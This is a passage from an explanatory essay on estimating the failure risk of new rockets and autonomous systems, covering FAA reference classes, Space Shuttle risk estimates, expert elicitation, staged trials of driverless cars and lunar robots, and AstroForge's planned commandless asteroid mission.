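| "Low" group | 26 | 5 | 19% | 9–38% |

A company in the "high" group could therefore report a 28% or a 71% chance of failure from the same data, depending on which class it used. The guide also allows companies to give less weight to less similar flights, so the company could report a figure in between. If the other 53 flights count half as much as the 14 in its own group, the estimate is 36%.

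The FAA considers the "high" group clearly different from the other two, but finds that those two overlap too much to treat separately. Even the clear result rests on only fourteen flights of about seven rocket designs, two per design, and a design fault that destroys the first rocket may also destroy the second.

The guide also requires a logical reason for each grouping. Its example of a grouping that makes no sense is flights 4, 8, 12 and 16. Without this requirement, a company could keep splitting the data until it found a group with favorable results. If it tried 20 meaningless splits, each with a 5% chance of looking significant, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that did.

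The choice of group still matters after the rocket starts flying. From the rocket's second flight on, the company has to include the rocket's own results, and the FAA usually wants it to combine them with those of similar rockets. A company that started from the "high" group and gave every flight equal weight would need about 23 successes in a row to bring the estimated chance of failure down to 28%.

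The guide has a simple check for estimates that are too low. For example, if a rocket with an 8% predicted chance of failure fails twice within eight flights, the company should reconsider its method. But even if 8% is correct, the next failure after the first will come within eight flights about half the time, so the check is only a reason to re-examine the method, not proof that the estimate is too low.

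### The Space Shuttle's disputed risk

Expert judgement was a poor guide to the Space Shuttle's risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, reported NASA's estimates of the chance of such an accident in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. They ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one.

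The Shuttle fleet eventually flew 135 times, and NASA lost two orbiters with their crews. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. With a 1 in 100 risk of loss per flight, it would have been 39%.

The engineers' estimate therefore fits the whole record, but it was probably far too low for the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's risk model and 30 years of experience to estimate the danger at each stage. Risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, then fell in steps after the Challenger and Columbia accidents showed engineers what to fix. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gives figures from the NASA analysis, as reported by the newspaper Florida Today: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011.

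These figures are uncertain too. Orr's (2015) slides on the Shuttle's software cite the published study as giving a 1 in 12 chance of loss for the first flight. If the newspaper's figures were right, NASA should have expected 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, but it had one. Under those figures, there was about a 25% chance of one loss or none, so the record doesn't contradict the reconstruction.

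A reference class would have given NASA a better early estimate than either group of experts. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. The Shuttle used two solid-fuel boosters, so that rate implies a failure on about 1 in 12 flights. This is close to the reconstruction partly by luck, because the reconstruction covers every cause of loss, not just the boosters. Feynman also thought a mature rocket would fail less often than the count suggests, and that careful inspection might bring the risk below 1 in 100 per booster.

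NASA officials rejected this class because its rockets had carried no people. They wrote that with a crew aboard, the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Carrying a crew can make engineers more careful, but the officials assumed the result of that care instead of measuring it.

Later estimates were closer but still seem to have been optimistic. After Challenger, a contractor put the risk at 1 in 78, then revised it to 1 in 248 to reflect improvements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. NASA's reconstruction put it at 1 in 90 in 2011, after more improvements.

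### Asking experts more carefully

Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for getting more useful estimates from experts. A coordinator defines the question precisely, so that one expert doesn't estimate the chance of an engine failure while another estimates the chance of losing the crew. The experts answer separately, give ranges as well as best guesses, and explain their reasoning. They may then see one another's answers and revise their own.

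Separate answers would have been especially useful at NASA, where estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would fail varied widely. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, their managers claimed 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100.

The combined estimate depends on the method used to combine the four answers. If the consultant's figure is taken as 1.5 in 100, the ordinary average is about 1 in 220, and it depends almost entirely on the most pessimistic expert. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 2,100 and gives the managers' figure as much influence as the consultant's.

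Coordinators can also test the experts. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, experts answer similar questions whose answers the coordinator knows, and if they do better than others, their estimates get more weight. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, such as the failure rates of older engines, and only four ranges contain the right answer. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 7,000 tests. But an expert who does well on older engines may still be wrong about a new one, and nobody can test estimates of one-in-a-million events in this way.

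As with simulations, doubt about an expert's claim can matter more than the claim. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% sure that a system's risk is 1 in 10 million per mission. If the risk is 1 in 100 when the assessor is wrong, the overall risk is about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the 10% doubt. Better ways of questioning experts might reveal that doubt, but usually only experience can reduce it.

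### Letting a small trial justify a larger one

In Strigini's example, 100 missions without a mishap would cut the overall risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,600, and 500 would cut it to about 1 in 135,000. A system with a 1-in-100 risk would probably have failed by then. But someone has to accept the higher risk of the early missions.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how quickly an operator can expand use of a system. The calculation starts from the operator's stated probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. The result depends on the ratio of the future operation the operator wants to the operation already completed without a mishap.

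| Initial confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further operation justified at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times the past record |
| 72% | 0.5 times |
| 82% | the same again |
| 90% | 3 times |
| 92% | 5 times |

One of their examples is a new driverless car. The developer is 80% sure that its accident rate is low enough to ignore in a short trial, and accepts a 10% chance of a mishap in each new stage. After one car has driven for a month without a mishap, the developer can run three for the next month, then nine. If all goes well, those nine can continue for about another four months.

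The first month is an exception because there is no record yet, and the calculation guarantees only an 80% chance of avoiding a mishap. The trial therefore has to start with something small enough that the operator can tolerate a failure.

Accumulated confidence justifies a shorter period of further operation when a fleet expands quickly. Suppose an operator has run five vehicles for two years without a mishap and has 92% initial confidence. This justifies running the same five vehicles for ten more years. If the operator instead starts adding ten vehicles a month, the justified period falls to about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year extends it to about 15 months.

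### When a clean record misleads

The method requires that the system and the way people use it stay the same, and a single mishap removes all the confidence. The assumption that the system may be faultless rarely fits learned software, but Bishop and colleagues suggest it may suit a simple safety monitor in a controlled setting such as a mine. For more complex systems, they allow a very small failure rate instead of zero, but then the operator needs other evidence to keep expanding.

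The Shuttle shows how badly the method can go wrong. Suppose a NASA manager had been 90% sure that the Shuttle had no dangerous design fault. After 24 flights without a loss, the formula would have given about 94% confidence that the next 120 would also be completed without one, but Challenger was lost on the next flight.

Counting those 24 flights as free of mishaps would have been a mistake, because hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on several of them, and the design allowed for no erosion. NASA took the flights' safe return as evidence that it could accept the damage. On one flight the erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a seal failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Bishop and colleagues recommend counting potential accidents as mishaps where the data allow it. By that standard, the erosion would have invalidated the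 claim to confidence before Challenger's final flight.

Operators can also weaken the test over time. At first, NASA certified engine parts for half the time that two samples had run without failing. Later it let one set of turbine blades run for as long as a set in which inspectors had found cracks. Then it argued that a cracked blade was not a failure unless it broke completely. Fixing the criteria in advance, as JAXA did for SLIM, would have made these changes easier to see.

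### The problem of easy cases

Even a strict record may provide little information about critical cases, because operators naturally start with easy ones. Suppose a dam-release rule handles every ordinary storm but fails in half of all 200-year floods. It would have a 95% chance of running 20 years without a failure, so a clean 20-year trial provides almost no evidence against this fault, however carefully the agency expanded the rule's use.

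Evidence partly carries over from hard conditions to easier ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car moving from winter to summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of the winter cases and 9% of the summer ones, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In this example, 1,000 winter cases without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 summer cases without one. An assessor going from summer to winter could not make the same assumption about the new season.

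Operators should therefore look for trials that are difficult for the system but where failure would do limited harm. Spacecraft engineers can deliberately create faults while a craft is in a safe orbit, as the Remote Agent team did. A flood agency can run a new rule alongside the old one without acting on it, then compare the two after each large flood. This removes the danger of trying the rule, but the agency still has to wait for large floods to make the comparison.

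Easy trials are still worth running, because ordinary faults can be as destructive as unusual ones. A safety switch in the wrong position nearly caused the loss of the Odysseus lander before it reached the Moon's surface. The FAA notes that first flights fail more often partly because design and manufacturing defects tend to appear early. An early trial can find such defects cheaply, but the operator should not count it as evidence about cases that did not arise in it.

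### Trust levels for robots on the Moon

Space engineers have started to formalise this kind of gradual expansion. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025) describes the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels, which Hobbs and colleagues proposed in 2023. The framework rates a system from 1 to 9 on how mature its technology is and, separately, on how much confidence users and developers can reasonably place in it. A system with high trust but low maturity could fail dangerously, while one with high maturity but low trust may go to waste.

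The Shuttle's managers were in the first position, but a rating might not have shown it, because they would have given their own trust a high score. The trust scale is useful only if each level requires evidence that outsiders can check. Its levels are also ranks, so moving from 6 to 7 doesn't mean the chance of failure falls by any particular amount.

The lunar method draws on experience with driverless cars, aviation, the space station, satellite rendezvous and Mars rovers. It divides deployment into phases, with metrics to decide when a system can advance, and the paper applies it to a planned test of construction robots. In the paper, the first robots on the Moon are expected to work alone, where a failure would destroy only the machine. Later ones would work near other equipment and eventually near astronauts. This order limits the harm at each stage, but moving soil safely alone gives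 a robot no record of avoiding people.

*A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* reports that software on the Mars rover Curiosity chose suitable scientific targets more than 93% of the time, and that the Perseverance rover used automatic navigation for 88% of its driving in its first year. The 93% figure measures performance, but the 88% figure measures only how much controllers relied on the system. Neither is evidence of how a rover would handle a rare hazard, because a poor choice of rock does little harm and people could still intervene.

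### AstroForge's mission without commands

AstroForge, a Californian asteroid-mining company, plans to remove that intervention altogether and have a control system called Solo make the decisions. Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, quotes the company's promise that its Autonomy-1 spacecraft, after leaving the rocket, will complete its mission "without a single command from the ground". *Początek nowej ery na orbicie* (2026), published on the Polish site Spider's Web, adds that people on Earth will be able to watch what the craft does.

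The mission has partial precedents. Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle, which carried cargo to the space station between 2008 and 2014, ran every phase of its flights autonomously, although the station's crew could override it. Japan's LEV-2 rover, which travelled to the Moon with the SLIM lander, drove, took pictures and sent back data without remote control. These cases show that parts of the plan are possible, but the vehicles ran different software for different tasks, so they are weak evidence of Solo's chance of success.

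The rocket has a clearer reference class. Autonomy-1 is due to fly on Stoke Space's Nova, whose first flight is planned for early 2027, according to *Компанія з видобутку копалин на астероїдах* on the Ukrainian site Футуро. The FAA's figures for new operators suggest a 28% chance of failure on an early flight, or about 71% if Nova belongs in the "high" group. Solo may therefore never run because of a launch failure.

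AstroForge has a short history. It lost contact with its Odin probe soon after launching it in early 2025. In *An update on Missions 1 and 2*, written before that flight, AstroForge acknowledged that "any new team building a new vehicle is a lot of risk". Its remaining tasks at the time included testing the navigation software, connecting the flight hardware to a simulation, and rehearsing the mission. Similar tests could provide evidence about Solo, especially if people outside the development team chose the simulated faults and AstroForge published both failures and successes.

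Before launch, outside experts could also estimate each phase's chance of success separately. If AstroForge has another spacecraft in orbit by then, it could conduct a true staged trial by running Solo there in the background and comparing Solo's decisions with those of human controllers. Going directly to a whole mission without commands is a large step, though the harm is limited because only an uncrewed craft is at risk.

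Different outcomes would provide very different evidence about Solo.

| Outcome | Evidence about Solo |
|---|---|
| The rocket fails | None |
| The mission succeeds and nothing unexpected happens | Solo can run a normal mission, but a stored list of commands might have done the same |
| The mission succeeds after an unplanned fault | Solo handled one hard case |
| The radio fails | Very little, unless the data arrive later |
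| Solo makes a bad decision and the craft is lost | Solo has at least one serious fault, which engineers may be able to identify |

In the first case, the FAA guide sensibly counts a phase as neither a success nor a failure if an earlier failure prevents it from starting. In the second, the number of Solo's decisions that a fixed schedule could not have made matters more than the total number it makes. Even a complete success would be a single trial, which supports only the claim that the success rate is above 5%.

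AstroForge should also decide before launch whether controllers may step in if the craft is in danger. Having that option would not spoil the test as long as they didn't use it. Stepping in would mean the mission was no longer free of commands, but it might save the craft and the record of what went wrong. Controllers could also write down the commands they would have sent at each important moment. Differences between those commands and Solo's actions would show engineers where to look for faults, even if the mission succeeded.
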